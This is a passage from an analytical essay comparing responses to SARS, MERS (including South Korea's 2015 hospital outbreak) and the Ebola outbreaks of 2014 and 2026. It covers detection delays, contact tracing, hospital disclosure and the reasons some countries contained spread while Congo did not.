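Here q is the share of infected contacts whom quarantine reaches before they become infectious. Without controls, a patient spends an average time D infecting others, and with controls that time is Dc. If R is 3, halving the infectious time and quarantining a third of infected contacts together reduce it to 1, while either measure alone would leave the epidemic growing.

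The formula gives every infectious day equal weight. Because SARS patients became more infectious over the first ten days, finding them early prevented more transmission than the formula implies. Isolating a patient after three days instead of six removes the three most infectious of those six days.

Cori, Boëlle and colleagues (2009), in *Temporal Variability and Social Heterogeneity in Disease Transmission*, estimated that Hong Kong patients at first spent more than 60 per cent of their infectious period outside hospital. That share had fallen below 20 per cent by early April and below 5 per cent by the end of the epidemic. The risk of transmission inside hospitals was close to zero by late March; otherwise, this shift would have achieved little. The reproduction number fell below one for health workers who became ill from 13 March and for the general public from 20 March, leaving aside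 the two largest superspreading events.

SARS later spread through hospitals in Taiwan also, even though the disease was by then known worldwide. Until 19 April, most of Taiwan's cases were in travellers. Over the following four weeks, 89 per cent of new cases were acquired in hospital. In *SARS Outbreak, Taiwan, 2003*, Hsieh, Chen and Hsu (2004) attribute part of the spread to delays in reclassifying suspected cases as probable, which left infectious patients in hospital without a firm diagnosis.

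### What alarm achieved

The global alert appears to have been the most useful result of the alarm. Doctors abroad learned from it what to look for, and many hospital staff later said it was one reason they had isolated imported cases quickly. A Singaporean doctor who fell ill in New York told a colleague by telephone, and German authorities took him off his flight in Frankfurt on 15 March. His journey led to no further cases in Germany.

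The evidence for travel measures is weaker. Researchers linked 29 infections to flights carrying patients with symptoms, 24 of them to a single flight on 15 March. After WHO recommended passenger screening on 27 March, at least 21 flights carried probable cases, but researchers confirmed no further transmission on any flight. However, some of those passengers may not have had SARS, and others may have been at an earlier stage of the illness when they travelled. WHO could not calculate how much its advice had reduced the risk.

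Mass quarantine found few patients for the number of people it affected. Hong Kong placed 19,386 family and social contacts under surveillance, and 223 of them, or 1.2 per cent, developed SARS. But those 223 made up about one in eight of the city's cases, and health workers could isolate them as soon as they showed symptoms. Surveillance was also less burdensome than confinement, which Hong Kong imposed on only 1,158 of the contacts.

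Some officials also lost their jobs because of the alarm, and early estimates put the economic damage in East Asia at 30 billion dollars. Fear of such damage had encouraged secrecy in China, but public exposure later forced a change of policy. Perceived severity thus led officials towards either secrecy or a change of policy, depending on whether they thought they could still keep the outbreak quiet.

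The timing in Hong Kong suggests that isolation and hospital precautions did more to reduce transmission than the most drastic measures. Transmission had begun to fall by mid-March, before WHO advised against travel to the city. The timing is imperfect evidence, because people may have begun avoiding one another, and a patient who fell ill on 20 March could still have infected someone a week later, when stronger rules applied. Cori and colleagues could not separate the effects of official measures from those of voluntary caution in the community. Transmission fell most inside hospitals, where protective equipment and better procedures are the more likely explanation.

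### Chance and season

The controls worked with little margin. Wallinga and Teunis estimate that the controls prevented about 77 per cent of the infections that would otherwise have occurred, enough to stop a disease with an R0 of up to 4.3. SARS had an R0 of about 3, but they still call the effort "barely sufficient". In their simulations, starting controls a week later made the average epidemic 2.6 times as large and four weeks longer.

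Some estimates of R0 leave no margin. Rui, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of transmissibility and measures effectiveness of SARS in 8 regions, China*, put it at about 6 in mainland China. But they assumed that patients with symptoms stay infectious for three weeks or more, which inflates the result. Cori and colleagues estimated an infectious period of 9.3 days.

Chance strongly influenced the size of each outbreak. Five people infected 103 of Singapore's first 201 patients, while 84 per cent of patients there infected nobody. When Wallinga and Teunis simulated 10,000 epidemics with the same biology and controls, 95 per cent had between 27 and 2,446 cases. The outbreaks in Vietnam and Hong Kong both fall within that range, so Vietnam's 63 cases do not prove that its response was better than Hong Kong's.

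This uneven spread probably limited the outbreak before anyone acted. If every case had infected three others ten days later, the patient in Foshan would have led to about 59,000 new infections in the tenth generation, in late February. Guangdong had reported 792 cases in total by then. Underreporting and local precautions may explain some of the difference, but many early chains of transmission must have died out on their own.

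Luck may also explain why so many countries escaped. The United States counted 27 imported cases and no local spread. If each patient had an 84 per cent chance of infecting nobody, as in Singapore, the chance of no spread would be below 1 per cent, which seems to favour good controls as the explanation. But in May only six of the country's probable cases had laboratory evidence of the virus, and with six real cases the chance is 35 per cent. The Singapore figure includes patients who were isolated early, so both results overstate the chance of escaping by luck alone. Luck is also less likely to protect a country from repeated importations. Lipsitch and colleagues calculate that with an R above about 2, an epidemic becomes very likely after as few as 20 introductions, even when most patients infect nobody.

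Warmer weather does not explain the turning point well. Transmission fell in March in Singapore, which is hot all year, and in Toronto, where winter had barely ended. Beijing's epidemic grew in April, and Taiwan's hospital outbreaks and Toronto's second wave came later. Summer may have helped to end the last chains of transmission, but a purely seasonal decline would have left some infections to start new outbreaks in the winter. SARS has not returned, apart from a few isolated cases, mostly after laboratory accidents.

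## MERS: highly lethal, slow to spread, and missed in hospitals

In 2012, nine years after SARS ended, laboratories identified a related virus, which causes Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), in patients from Saudi Arabia and Jordan. People catch MERS from dromedary camels and can then pass it on, mostly in hospitals and households, according to WHO's *Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus (MERS-CoV)* (2025). Fever, cough and shortness of breath usually begin five or six days after exposure, and most reported patients develop pneumonia. There is no vaccine or specific treatment.

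By 5 October 2026 WHO had counted 2,643 confirmed MERS cases and 965 deaths, a CFR of 37 per cent. Saudi Arabia accounts for 84 per cent of the cases. Avian Flu Diary's *WHO DON* (2026) reproduces these totals and quotes WHO's warning that missed mild cases may inflate the CFR. Even so, the CFR for MERS is almost four times that for SARS.

MERS should also be easier to contain. As with SARS, the amount of virus in a patient peaks in the second week of illness (Savvides and Siegel, 2020, *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*). Outside hospitals, each patient usually infects fewer than one other person.

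### A disease that dies out and keeps coming back

A rough estimate of R comes from the Saudi case counts that WHO's regional office for the Eastern Mediterranean publishes. Up to April 2026, WHO EMRO (2026) lists 1,227 primary cases, whose infection did not come from a known patient, and 990 secondary cases, whose infection did. Nine more have an unknown source. If each case infects R others on average, the secondary cases should equal R times all cases:

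R ≈ 990 / 2,226 ≈ 0.44

At an R of 0.44, one infection from a camel leads on average to a chain of 1/(1 − 0.44), or about 1.8 cases in total. The true R may be higher. Six of the eight Saudi patients in 2026 knew of no contact with camels, and some patients like them may have caught the virus from a person whose illness was too mild to notice. The estimate also includes the effect of isolating patients, so it is not R0.

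The average hides some large hospital outbreaks. In April 2014, Jeddah recorded more cases than any other place has in a month. *MERS coronavirus* attributes more than 60 per cent of the cases in that outbreak to spread between people in hospitals where infection control was missing or had broken down. Saudi Arabia's annual total rose from 5 cases in 2012 to 162 in 2013 and 662 in 2014, so for a time MERS appeared to be growing. The total then fell to 453 in 2015 and 141 in 2018.

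Alarm over these outbreaks mainly affected health care. *A Comparative Analysis of Factors Influencing Two Outbreaks* links the dismissal of the Saudi health minister, Abdullah al-Rabeeah, to the panic after the outbreak was announced. Many people who depended on camels for a living refused to believe that the animals were the source, and in 2015 some joined a social media campaign that urged people to kiss their camels.

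The slow spread probably explains much of the inaction on camels. Infected camels show little sign of illness, so their owners have little reason to remove them. MERS has killed 870 people in Saudi Arabia, about 60 a year. A cull or a ban on trade would have imposed a large and immediate cost on many families, whereas better hygiene could stop the hospital outbreaks, the most alarming part of the problem. Leaving the camels alone was defensible if the virus didn't change, but each human infection gives it another chance to adapt to people.

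WHO's Emergency Committee on MERS reasoned similarly. It met ten times between July 2013 and September 2015 and advised against declaring a PHEIC each time, mainly because it saw no sustained transmission between people in the community. In May 2014, after the surge in Jeddah, the committee thought the situation had become more serious but gave the same advice. It could have decided otherwise, since a PHEIC requires a risk of international spread and travellers had already carried the virus to other continents. But almost all of those exported cases led to no further spread, and the committee has so far been right about community transmission.

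MERS cases have been rare since 2020. WHO attributes the decline largely to hospital precautions and changes in behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospital precautions alone do not explain the decline well, because Saudi Arabia's primary cases, those not traced to another patient, also fell, from 128 in 2019 to 5 in 2022. Either people changed their behaviour around camels or many of the earlier primary cases had caught the virus from other people. WHO has not ruled out that immunity to COVID-19 gives some protection against MERS.

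### Nine days in South Korea

The largest outbreak outside the Middle East began with a 68-year-old South Korean businessman who flew home on 4 May 2015 after visiting Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He had not touched a camel or visited a hospital there, and he felt well when he landed. *The first case of the 2015 Korean Middle East Respiratory Syndrome outbreak* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reconstructs what he did after his fever began on 11 May.

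| Place | Dates in May | Contacts later traced |
|---|---|---|
| Asan Seoul Clinic | 12 and 14 | 4 |
| Pyeongtaek St. Mary's Hospital | 15–17 | 672 |
| 365 Clinic | 17 | 39 |
| Samsung Medical Center, Seoul | 17, then 18–20 | 23 |

At St. Mary's he shared a room and went to other parts of the building for scans and tests. The laboratory found two common bacteria that cause pneumonia, so his doctors had an ordinary explanation for his illness. When antibiotics did not help, he left for the 365 Clinic, where the doctor who examined him had never heard of MERS and later caught it. The clinic referred him to a larger hospital. Samsung Medical Center's emergency department had no bed for him on the first day, so he went home and returned the next morning.

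On 19 May doctors at Samsung reported him as a suspected case because he was getting worse despite antibiotics and had told them about his travels. A test confirmed MERS the next day, nine days after his first symptoms. By then he had infected 28 people: 11 patients, 13 relatives, carers or visitors, and 4 medical staff.

The government had taken MERS seriously. The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) had set up a MERS team in June 2013 and rehearsed its response at ports of entry and with local governments. But airport screening cannot detect an infection in someone who falls ill a week later, and ordinary clinics and travellers had received too little warning. The high CFR of MERS could not prompt caution while the doctors treating this patient thought he had something else. His worsening condition eventually made doctors suspicious, but only after it had led him to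 move from one hospital to another.

The delay was not unusually long. Even in Saudi Arabia, where doctors know the disease well, the median time from first symptoms to confirmation was six days for the eight patients of 2026. The difference was larger in the time from hospital admission to confirmation, which was two days for the median Saudi patient and five for the Korean one.

### The larger wave came after the diagnosis

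Most of the outbreak happened after KCDC knew it was dealing with MERS. The first patient infected 28 people, those 28 infected about 120 more, and those 120 infected about 26. Investigators could not assign another 11 cases to a generation. The average number of new infections per patient fell from 28 to 4.3 and then to about 0.2.

The second wave happened mainly because KCDC at first monitored too few people. Noh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) write in *Effect of Information Disclosure Policy on Control of Infectious Disease* that KCDC's definition of a close contact was unclear and did not match WHO's. Most of the people infected at St. Mary's had stayed in other rooms, and several left for other hospitals before anyone told them they were at risk.

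One of them, a 35-year-old man known as Patient 14, developed a fever on 21 May, the day after the first diagnosis. On 27 May he went to Samsung's emergency room, where he spent 58 hours coughing among other patients and their visitors. KCDC discovered on 29 May that he was there. Investigators later counted almost 1,600 people who might have been exposed, and about 80 of them caught the virus.

Patient 16, also infected at St. Mary's, spent six days in a shared room at a hospital in Daejeon and then moved to another hospital. *Hospital Outbreaks of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome, Daejeon, South Korea, 2015* reports that he spread the virus for the first ten days of his illness, while the people around him wore no protective equipment. He infected 13 people at the first hospital and 10 at the second, according to *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea*.

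Five people caused 83 per cent of the infections. The amount of virus they carried may have contributed, since patients who infected others tended to have more of it in their sputum. Park and colleagues blame crowded wards and emergency rooms, and a health system in which patients went from hospital to hospital looking for treatment. Almost nobody caught MERS at home, but relatives often do much of the nursing in Korean hospitals, and family members and visitors made up about a third of all cases.

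Isolation worked where health workers applied it promptly. The son of another patient ignored medical advice and flew to Hong Kong on 26 May, then travelled on to mainland China. The Chinese authorities isolated him the next day, after a warning from Korea, and none of his 78 close contacts fell ill. Doctors in South Korea also became quicker at confirming cases. Among the 36 cases at St. Mary's, the median time from symptoms to confirmation was eight days, but *Epidemiologic features of the first MERS outbreak in Korea* reports that it shortened significantly as the outbreak went on.

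The last new case came in early July. South Korea had 186 cases and 38 deaths, a CFR of 20 per cent. That is well below the global figure, perhaps because tracers tested contacts and found milder cases. The government had quarantined 16,993 people, about 91 for every case, and the economic loss was an estimated 8.5 billion dollars. WHO's committee met in June and again advised against declaring a PHEIC.

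Bad luck also played a part. Travellers brought 24 cases to countries outside the Middle East, not counting South Korea's, and only four led to further infection, according to *The clinical and virological features of the first imported case*. Even a long delay in diagnosis is often harmless. In Qatar in 2026, one man's first test was negative, and doctors confirmed MERS only two weeks after his symptoms began. He and a second, unrelated patient had 99 contacts between them, all of whom tested negative, according to Contagion Live's *WHO Reports 2 MERS Cases in Qatar, First Since 2022* (2026).

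### The hospitals nobody would name

For more than two weeks the South Korean government refused to say which hospitals had treated MERS patients. Officials feared alarming the public unnecessarily and harming the hospitals' business, according to *COVID-19 Pandemic, Transparency, and “Polidemic” in the Republic of Korea* (Kang and Lee, 2021). Rumours spread online instead, and in one survey about seven in ten people said they did not trust the government's response.

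The secrecy may also have helped the virus spread. If the government had named St. Mary's on 20 May, then a week later staff in Samsung's emergency room would have had a reason to isolate a man with pneumonia who had just been a patient at St. Mary's. People who had visited St. Mary's could have watched for symptoms and warned their doctors.

The government gradually gave in and named the hospitals, starting with St. Mary's and Samsung. On 7 June, when the country had 64 cases, acting prime minister Choi Kyung-hwan released a full list of 24, according to *S. Korea identifies 24 MERS-affected hospitals* (2015). Six had confirmed cases, and MERS patients had visited the other 18.

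Noh and colleagues used daily counts of confirmed cases to test whether naming the hospitals, which they date to 5 June, helped. In their model, daily cases jumped by about ten at that point and then declined, and they conclude that disclosure was very effective. This is doubtful because the median incubation period was about seven days and a test took another two or three, so infections prevented on 5 June would have lowered the count only from about the middle of the month. Confirmed cases had already peaked on 7 June, which fits better with Patient 14's isolation on 30 May. The study also had no control group, and hospitals were tightening their precautions during the same weeks. Disclosure may still have helped by bringing exposed people forward and shortening the end of the outbreak.

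### What South Korea changed

The political reaction was severe. The Korea Times (2016) reported that in January 2016 the state auditor asked the health ministry to discipline 16 officials, including KCDC's director, Yang Byung-guk. The government raised the director's post to the rank of vice-minister that month.

New laws addressed several of the failures of 2015:

- **Tracing:** amendments passed in the second half of 2015 let health officials obtain patients' phone locations and card payments, so that tracers no longer had to rely on what a sick person remembered.
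- **Disclosure:** a law in force since 6 January 2016 lets KCDC publish the names of affected hospitals.
- **Testing:** from 2016 the authorities could approve a test for emergency use before it had a full licence. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* treats the MERS outbreak as the event that led to this power.
- **Isolation:** large hospitals had until the end of 2018 to install rooms with negative air pressure, which keeps contaminated air from escaping.

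South Korea used the tracing and testing powers heavily against COVID-19 in 2020, but MERS had already returned in September 2018, with a traveller from Kuwait. Doctors isolated him, and a laboratory confirmed the disease on 8 September, the day after he landed. KCDC monitored 21 close contacts and 427 casual ones, far more people than it had first monitored in 2015. All the close contacts tested negative five days later, and the virus spread no further. One case is weak evidence for the reforms, since most imported cases elsewhere had infected nobody either, but unlike in 2015, the patient did not spend nine days moving between clinics and crowded wards.

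## Ebola in 2014 and 2026: contained in some countries and not in others

In theory, health services should be able to contain every Ebola outbreak. The viruses spread through direct contact with the blood and other body fluids of people who are ill or dead. Symptoms begin two to 21 days after infection, and WHO states that people infected with Bundibugyo virus, the cause of the 2026 epidemic, cannot pass it on until symptoms begin. Theta is therefore close to zero. Patients soon become gravely ill, and about half of laboratory-confirmed patients die.

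Most estimates of R0 for the West African epidemic of 2013 to 2016 were around 2 or a little lower. Isolation could therefore have stopped the epidemic by preventing just over half of transmission, compared with about 75 per cent for SARS.

Ebola patients are harder to isolate than one would expect from these numbers. The bodies of people who die of Ebola remain infectious, and mourners in many affected areas wash and touch the dead, so isolation has to extend to funerals. The first symptoms are fever, tiredness and a sore throat, which in Central Africa are usually caused by malaria or a milder illness. So a patient may spend the first days at home with relatives or on a general ward. Even so, most outbreaks have ended quickly. According to WHO, the previous outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, in Congo in 2012, ended after about three months and 59 cases. There was no vaccine then either.

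### West Africa and Nigeria, 2014

The West African epidemic began in December 2013 in a village in Guinea, a country whose doctors had never seen Ebola. Laboratories identified the virus in March 2014, when Guinea had about 50 known cases. New cases then fell for a few weeks, and some officials thought the outbreak was nearly over, but the virus was spreading unnoticed into Liberia and Sierra Leone. WHO declared a PHEIC on 8 August, more than four months after the virus was identified. By then nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually caused 11,325 deaths and more than 28,600 cases, according to Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026).

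On 20 July 2014 a sick traveller from Liberia, Patrick Sawyer, collapsed at the airport in Lagos, Nigeria's largest city. Doctors at a private hospital first treated him for malaria. When the drugs did not help, they suspected Ebola because of where he had come from, and refused to let him leave. He died on 25 July, after infecting several staff. One of his contacts slipped away to Port Harcourt and started a second chain of transmission there. Health workers, many of them from Nigeria's polio programme, traced nearly 900 people and made about 18,500 visits to check on them. Twenty people caught the virus and eight died. WHO declared the Nigerian outbreak over on 20 October.

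Nigeria was lucky that Sawyer was too ill to travel on into the city and that a strike by public-sector doctors kept him off a crowded public ward. Its doctors also had a warning that Guinea's had lacked, because Ebola was widely known in the region by July. WHO declared a PHEIC only two weeks after Sawyer's death. By then Nigeria had identified its first case, which took less than a week, and had begun tracing the people at risk, almost all of whom it found.

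### Three months unseen in Congo

Genetic sequencing suggests that the Congolese epidemic began in February 2026, as ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reported in August. It probably started around Mongbwalu, a busy mining town in Ituri, and patients seeking treatment carried it to the provincial capital, Bunia. Doctors mistook some early cases for malaria or typhoid.

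Ebola's reputation for causing bleeding may have made it harder to recognise. Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026) reviewed Uganda's response to the same virus in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* and found that patients mostly had fever and stomach symptoms, with little obvious bleeding. Staff who had learned to look for bleeding could easily miss the disease, though it was as deadly as people expected.

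Health officials began to suspect Ebola in mid-April, after a series of deaths, according to Michigan Public's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC but still isn't nearly enough* (2026). The laboratory in Bunia tested the first samples on 30 April with a GeneXpert, an automated machine that Congo relies on for Ebola surveillance. Those samples tested negative, as did more samples over the next two weeks.

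The tests were negative because the GeneXpert cartridge detects only Ebola virus, the species that caused most earlier outbreaks. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that the machine accepts only its manufacturer's kits, and the manufacturer had none for Bundibugyo virus. Companies had developed most of the simpler tests during or after epidemics of the more common species, and funding for new tests tends to run out when an outbreak ends. Laboratories with more complex equipment could detect a wider range of Ebola species, but the samples had to reach them first.

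On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness in Mongbwalu. Four health workers there had died within four days. Investigators reached the area on 13 May, and the national laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus within two days. When the government declared the outbreak on 15 May, it knew of 246 suspected cases.

The false negatives account for only about two weeks of the roughly three-month detection lag, although they have received much of the blame. If one infection in mid-February had grown to 246 cases by 15 May, cases would have doubled about every 11 days and reached about 100 by 30 April. A correct test result that day would have made the outbreak less than half as large when it was announced, though still about twice the size of Guinea's in March 2014. This estimate is rough because some of the 246 people may have had other illnesses and many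 real cases were missing from the count. It does suggest that most of the three months had passed before anyone tested for the virus, though most of the cases probably came later.

### Four unexplained clusters

The epidemic may have been detectable earlier. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, describe four events that their surveillance programme at Boston University, BEACON, reported in the ten weeks before the declaration. In each event, people had symptoms compatible with a viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of illnesses that includes Ebola.

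- **9 March, North Kivu, Congo:** officials investigated a suspected Ebola case near Beni, but never published the laboratory results.
- **10 March, Kasaï, Congo:** one patient had died after vomiting blood, and several neighbours reportedly had similar symptoms. An Ebola test was negative, according to unofficial reports.
- **30 March, Burundi:** 35 people fell ill near the Congolese border and five died. Tests for more than 200 pathogens found no cause.
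- **22 April, South Sudan:** three people were ill, and the first tests ruled out Ebola virus and three other viruses.

Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that any of the four belonged to the Bundibugyo outbreak. Similar clusters are common in the region and generally turn out to be more familiar diseases. Kasaï is also far from Ituri, and the cluster in Burundi stopped growing. The suspected case near Beni, in North Kivu, is the most plausible link because the province borders Ituri and the date fits an epidemic that began in February, but a single unresolved case is weak evidence.

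The negative results are also inconclusive, because a laboratory in Kasaï or South Sudan that tested only for the most common Ebola species would have missed Bundibugyo virus, as the laboratory in Bunia did. BEACON's reports also drew on public information, so health authorities may have known the answers without publishing them.

Congo could have sent samples from these clusters for broader testing, even though it could not have declared an emergency over every one like them. Testing would have cost very little compared with an epidemic of more than 12,000 cases. It seems worthwhile for any unexplained cluster with several deaths, even if nine out of ten pose no wider threat.

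### The same virus in Uganda

The first known infected traveller entered Uganda from Congo on 8 May. The first patient diagnosed in Uganda, a 59-year-old Congolese man, entered a private hospital in Kampala on 11 May. He died there on 14 May, and his body was back in Congo the same day. A sample from his admission tested positive on 15 May, so Uganda confirmed its outbreak on the day Congo declared its own.

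The hospital was slow to recognise the disease. One of its nurses caught the virus and spent almost two weeks in intensive care, according to Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026). A leader of the Congolese community in Kampala, not the hospital, alerted the health ministry's director general to the case on 14 May. Uganda had also received informal notice of suspected cases in Ituri.

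The ministry responded quickly once it knew. It appointed someone to run the response within three hours of confirmation, began admitting contacts to an isolation unit within six, and sent mobile laboratories to two border towns within a day. Kayiwa and colleagues credit an existing 84-bed treatment unit, stocks of protective equipment, trained laboratory staff and teams that were ready to leave. Uganda had acquired these over nearly two decades of Ebola outbreaks.

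By 8 July Uganda had recorded 20 cases, 15 of them imported, and had identified 831 contacts. It recorded no more cases after that. The government announced on 28 July that local transmission had stopped, and then completed the required monitoring period, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). Two of the 20 patients died.

| Outbreak | Virus emerged or arrived | Laboratory identification | Cases | Deaths |
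|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | December 2013 | March 2014 | Over 28,600 | 11,325 |
| Nigeria | 20 July 2014 | Within a week | 20 | 8 |
| Congo | About February 2026 | 14–15 May 2026 | 12,550 by 2 December | 6,209 |
| Uganda | 8 May 2026 | 15 May 2026 | 20 | 2 |

Uganda had 20 cases, 15 imported and five infected locally, so each case caused about 0.25 others on average. If each imported patient had infected two people, Uganda would have had 30 local cases in the first generation alone. Luck is unlikely to explain so large a difference across 15 importations, although some of the travellers were already seriously ill and went directly to hospital, where staff could isolate them.

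Kayiwa and colleagues measured Uganda's speed against a standard that allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and another seven to complete the first measures. Uganda detected the outbreak in six days, notified the authorities in less than one and completed the first measures in two. In an earlier study of 41 events in five countries, only about half met the target for detection. Uganda's result is less impressive than it looks, because the count started when the first infected person crossed the border and left out the outbreak's earlier months in Congo. Most participants in the review also worked for the health ministry or its partners, so they were partly judging their own work.

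Uganda knew what to look for within days, so its success does not prove that it would have detected the virus in February if the epidemic had started there. Its 2022 outbreak is a fairer comparison, because Sudan virus, another Ebola species without a licensed vaccine, spread in central Uganda for several weeks before a laboratory identified it. Uganda ended that outbreak in less than four months, after 142 confirmed cases. A capable health service can therefore contain an outbreak after a delay of weeks, though more people are infected than when it has a warning.

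Other countries also contained the virus in 2026, or appear to have. Kenya had nine cases and two deaths, and traced all 135 contacts linked to the first patient, according to allAfrica's *46 Ebola Contacts Set for Release* (2026). In October, Nigeria found the virus in a woman who had flown in from Uganda and spent several days in a private hospital before her diagnosis, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Confirms Imported Ebola Case in FCT, Identifies 44 Contacts* (2026). By 9 November, Nigeria had identified 62 contacts and no further cases, allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026) reported. On 17 November, WHO reported no new cases in either country, but both still had to complete a 42-day countdown, twice the longest incubation period.

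In November, WHO no longer listed Uganda as having an outbreak, so the woman's journey does not show where she was infected. She may have caught the virus elsewhere, or Uganda may have missed an infection.

Doctors at private hospitals in Lagos, Abuja and Kampala treated Ebola patients for days without knowing they had the disease. A delay of a few days matters less for Ebola than for a disease that spreads faster. An outbreak that doubles every 11 days grows by about 40 per cent in five days, and contact tracers can still reach nearly everyone involved.

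### Following contacts in a war zone

When Congo announced its outbreak, tracers had listed 65 contacts for 246 suspected cases, and several of those contacts had fallen ill and died before anyone could isolate them. Uganda listed about 42 contacts for each case.

Contact tracing in Congo improved greatly and then stalled. In early June health workers had followed up only about 45 per cent of known contacts, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sharp decline in number of suspected Ebola Bundibugyo virus cases*. On 12 August they saw 84 per cent of the 20,740 listed contacts. In the eight weeks to early December the weekly rate was between 79 and 84 per cent, below WHO's target of 95 per cent.

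Even meeting the target would not be enough by itself, because the rate covers only contacts whom tracers have identified. ABC News reported that 60 to 70 per cent of new cases in August occurred outside the group under observation. A team could visit everyone on its list each day and still miss most of the people about to become infectious.

Many patients never reached isolation. WHO reported that 452 of the 720 deaths in the three weeks to 17 November occurred outside treatment centres, and that young children were especially likely to die outside them. Relatives had probably nursed many of these patients without protection, and those who died at home also needed a safe burial. When nearly two thirds of deaths occur outside treatment centres, isolation may well be preventing less than half of transmission.

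A lack of laboratory capacity does not explain why this continued. By June, seven laboratories and one mobile unit in north-eastern Congo could detect Bundibugyo virus, and the one in Bunia usually had results within 12 hours. They used RadiOne machines, which Congolese laboratories already had for mpox. Samples from remote areas could still take days to arrive, but the testing backlog had mostly cleared by the time Congo had around 900 confirmed cases, and more than 11,000 came later.

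WHO ranks armed conflict as the biggest obstacle. It recorded 12 attacks on health care between when the PHEIC was declared and 12 August, and warned that such attacks kept response teams and patients away. More than 270,000 displaced people were already living in Ituri in May. Contact tracers have to find each contact every day for three weeks, which may be impossible if the contact has fled or the road is closed. Contact follow-up is lowest in North Kivu, and WHO reported in December that insecurity was still rising.

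Distrust was another problem. Some people believed that Ebola was not real, while others, including pregnant women, avoided health centres because they feared catching it there. That fear was reasonable, since at least 155 health workers had caught the virus by 9 August and 45 of them had died. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reported that in November WHO's Emergency Committee was still calling for measures against unsafe injections and other causes of infection in clinics. Fear of a disease can keep people away from the places where health workers would isolate them.

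Treatment could give people a reason to come forward. Only 10 per cent of Uganda's 20 patients died, whereas Congo's crude case fatality rate (CFR) was 49.5 per cent on 2 December. Even with so few patients in Uganda, the difference is too large to be chance. Better and earlier care probably explains some of it, and so does more thorough tracing, which finds milder cases. Within Congo, the CFR was also lower among infected health workers, at 29 per cent. But a family that has only seen relatives enter a treatment centre and die may reasonably doubt that treatment helps.

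There is also no licensed vaccine against Bundibugyo virus. During the 2018 to 2020 epidemic in the same part of Congo, health workers vaccinated patients' contacts, which protected them and gave them a reason to cooperate. That vaccine is for Ebola virus, and its effect against Bundibugyo virus is uncertain. A trial of treatments began on 2 July, and in August WHO's advisers recommended a trial of the vaccine. In November the Emergency Committee asked for faster progress on both.

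Money also ran short. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, complained on 28 May that donors' pledges had shrunk from 500 million dollars to 290 million in a week, according to Think Global Health. By August some health workers had gone on strike because nobody had paid them. Teams can visit fewer contacts when staff are unpaid and vehicles are missing, even if donors have pledged money.

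### War, aid cuts or missed signals

People disagree about which of these failures mattered most. Many critics blame the United States, which closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, in 2025 and cut staff at its disease control agency. Others blame WHO or the area's remoteness. Mukesh Kapila, a columnist for Health Policy Watch, weighs several explanations in *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026) and finds that the available data are not enough to separate their effects.

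Kapila cites two lines of research on how conflict affected the epidemic of 2018 to 2020. One study found that violence seriously disrupted the response, though it relied largely on modelling and judgement. Other researchers found no significant short-term link between the number of violent incidents and the rate of transmission, and only a modest link over the whole epidemic. Kapila mentions an estimate that conflict caused 12 per cent of Congo's cholera outbreaks, but cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water, so that figure has little bearing on Ebola.

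Conflict could still have a substantial effect despite the weak statistical link. A single attack may keep teams out of an area for months, and unreached areas also report fewer cases, which would hide the connection. But Congo ended the earlier epidemic in the same region during the fighting, after 3,317 confirmed cases, so Ebola can be contained during conflict, at least when there is a vaccine.

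Two other outbreaks are evidence against aid cuts as the main cause. In September 2025, after USAID had closed, Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in Kasaï and ended it within three months, after 64 cases. In West Africa, the virus went undetected for about three months in 2013 and 2014, long before the cuts. The Kasaï outbreak was easier to contain, however, because it involved the more common species of the virus, for which Congo had a working test and a vaccine. Aid cuts may have removed the spare capacity that a harder outbreak required. Kapila considers the evidence that underfunded health systems contributed to the failure stronger than the evidence that conflict did, but does not think the two together fully explain it.

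He himself emphasizes the deaths of four health workers. Malaria, typhoid and yellow fever are common in Ituri, but they seldom kill the staff who care for patients, whereas Ebola often does. A cluster of deaths among staff should therefore have raised suspicion immediately, as infections among hospital workers did with SARS in Hanoi. The declaration came ten days after the alert of 5 May.

Kapila is right that the deaths were a distinctive signal, but by then the virus had been spreading for more than two months. An instant diagnosis on 5 May would have brought the declaration forward by ten days. That is slightly less than one doubling at the rate estimated above, too little to have kept the epidemic as small as Uganda's.

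Much of the disagreement arises because late detection and continued spread had partly different causes. The wrong test, misdiagnosis and weak surveillance delayed detection. Insecurity, mistrust and lack of money matter more for the spread after 15 May, when responders knew which virus they were fighting. Aid cuts could have contributed to both, but the evidence is clearer for continued spread, because there are records of strikes and shrinking pledges but not of any cases that went undetected in March.

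### What the early declaration achieved

In May 2026, WHO declared an emergency within about two days of the laboratory result, compared with more than four months in 2014. Donors and governments also responded quickly in public, according to Think Global Health. If early declarations decided the outcome, Congo should have done much better than West Africa.

In absolute numbers, the 2026 outbreak was worse. By 2 December, 201 days after the declaration, WHO had counted 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths. At the same point in 2014, West Africa had reported about 8,400 cases, including suspected ones.

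But Congo also started from a case count five times as high as West Africa's. From declaration to day 201, reported cases grew about 50-fold in Congo and about 170-fold in West Africa. The comparison is imperfect because Congo's starting figure included suspected cases and its later one did not. Even so, the epidemic seems to have grown more slowly after the declaration in 2026 than in 2014. The faster mobilisation and Congo's long experience with Ebola may both have helped.

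The number of new confirmed cases each day has also stopped rising.

| Period in 2026 | New confirmed cases per day in Congo |
|---|---|
| 1–17 June | 36 |
| 17 June–12 August | 67 |
| 12–26 August | 81 |
| 26 August–17 November | 70 |
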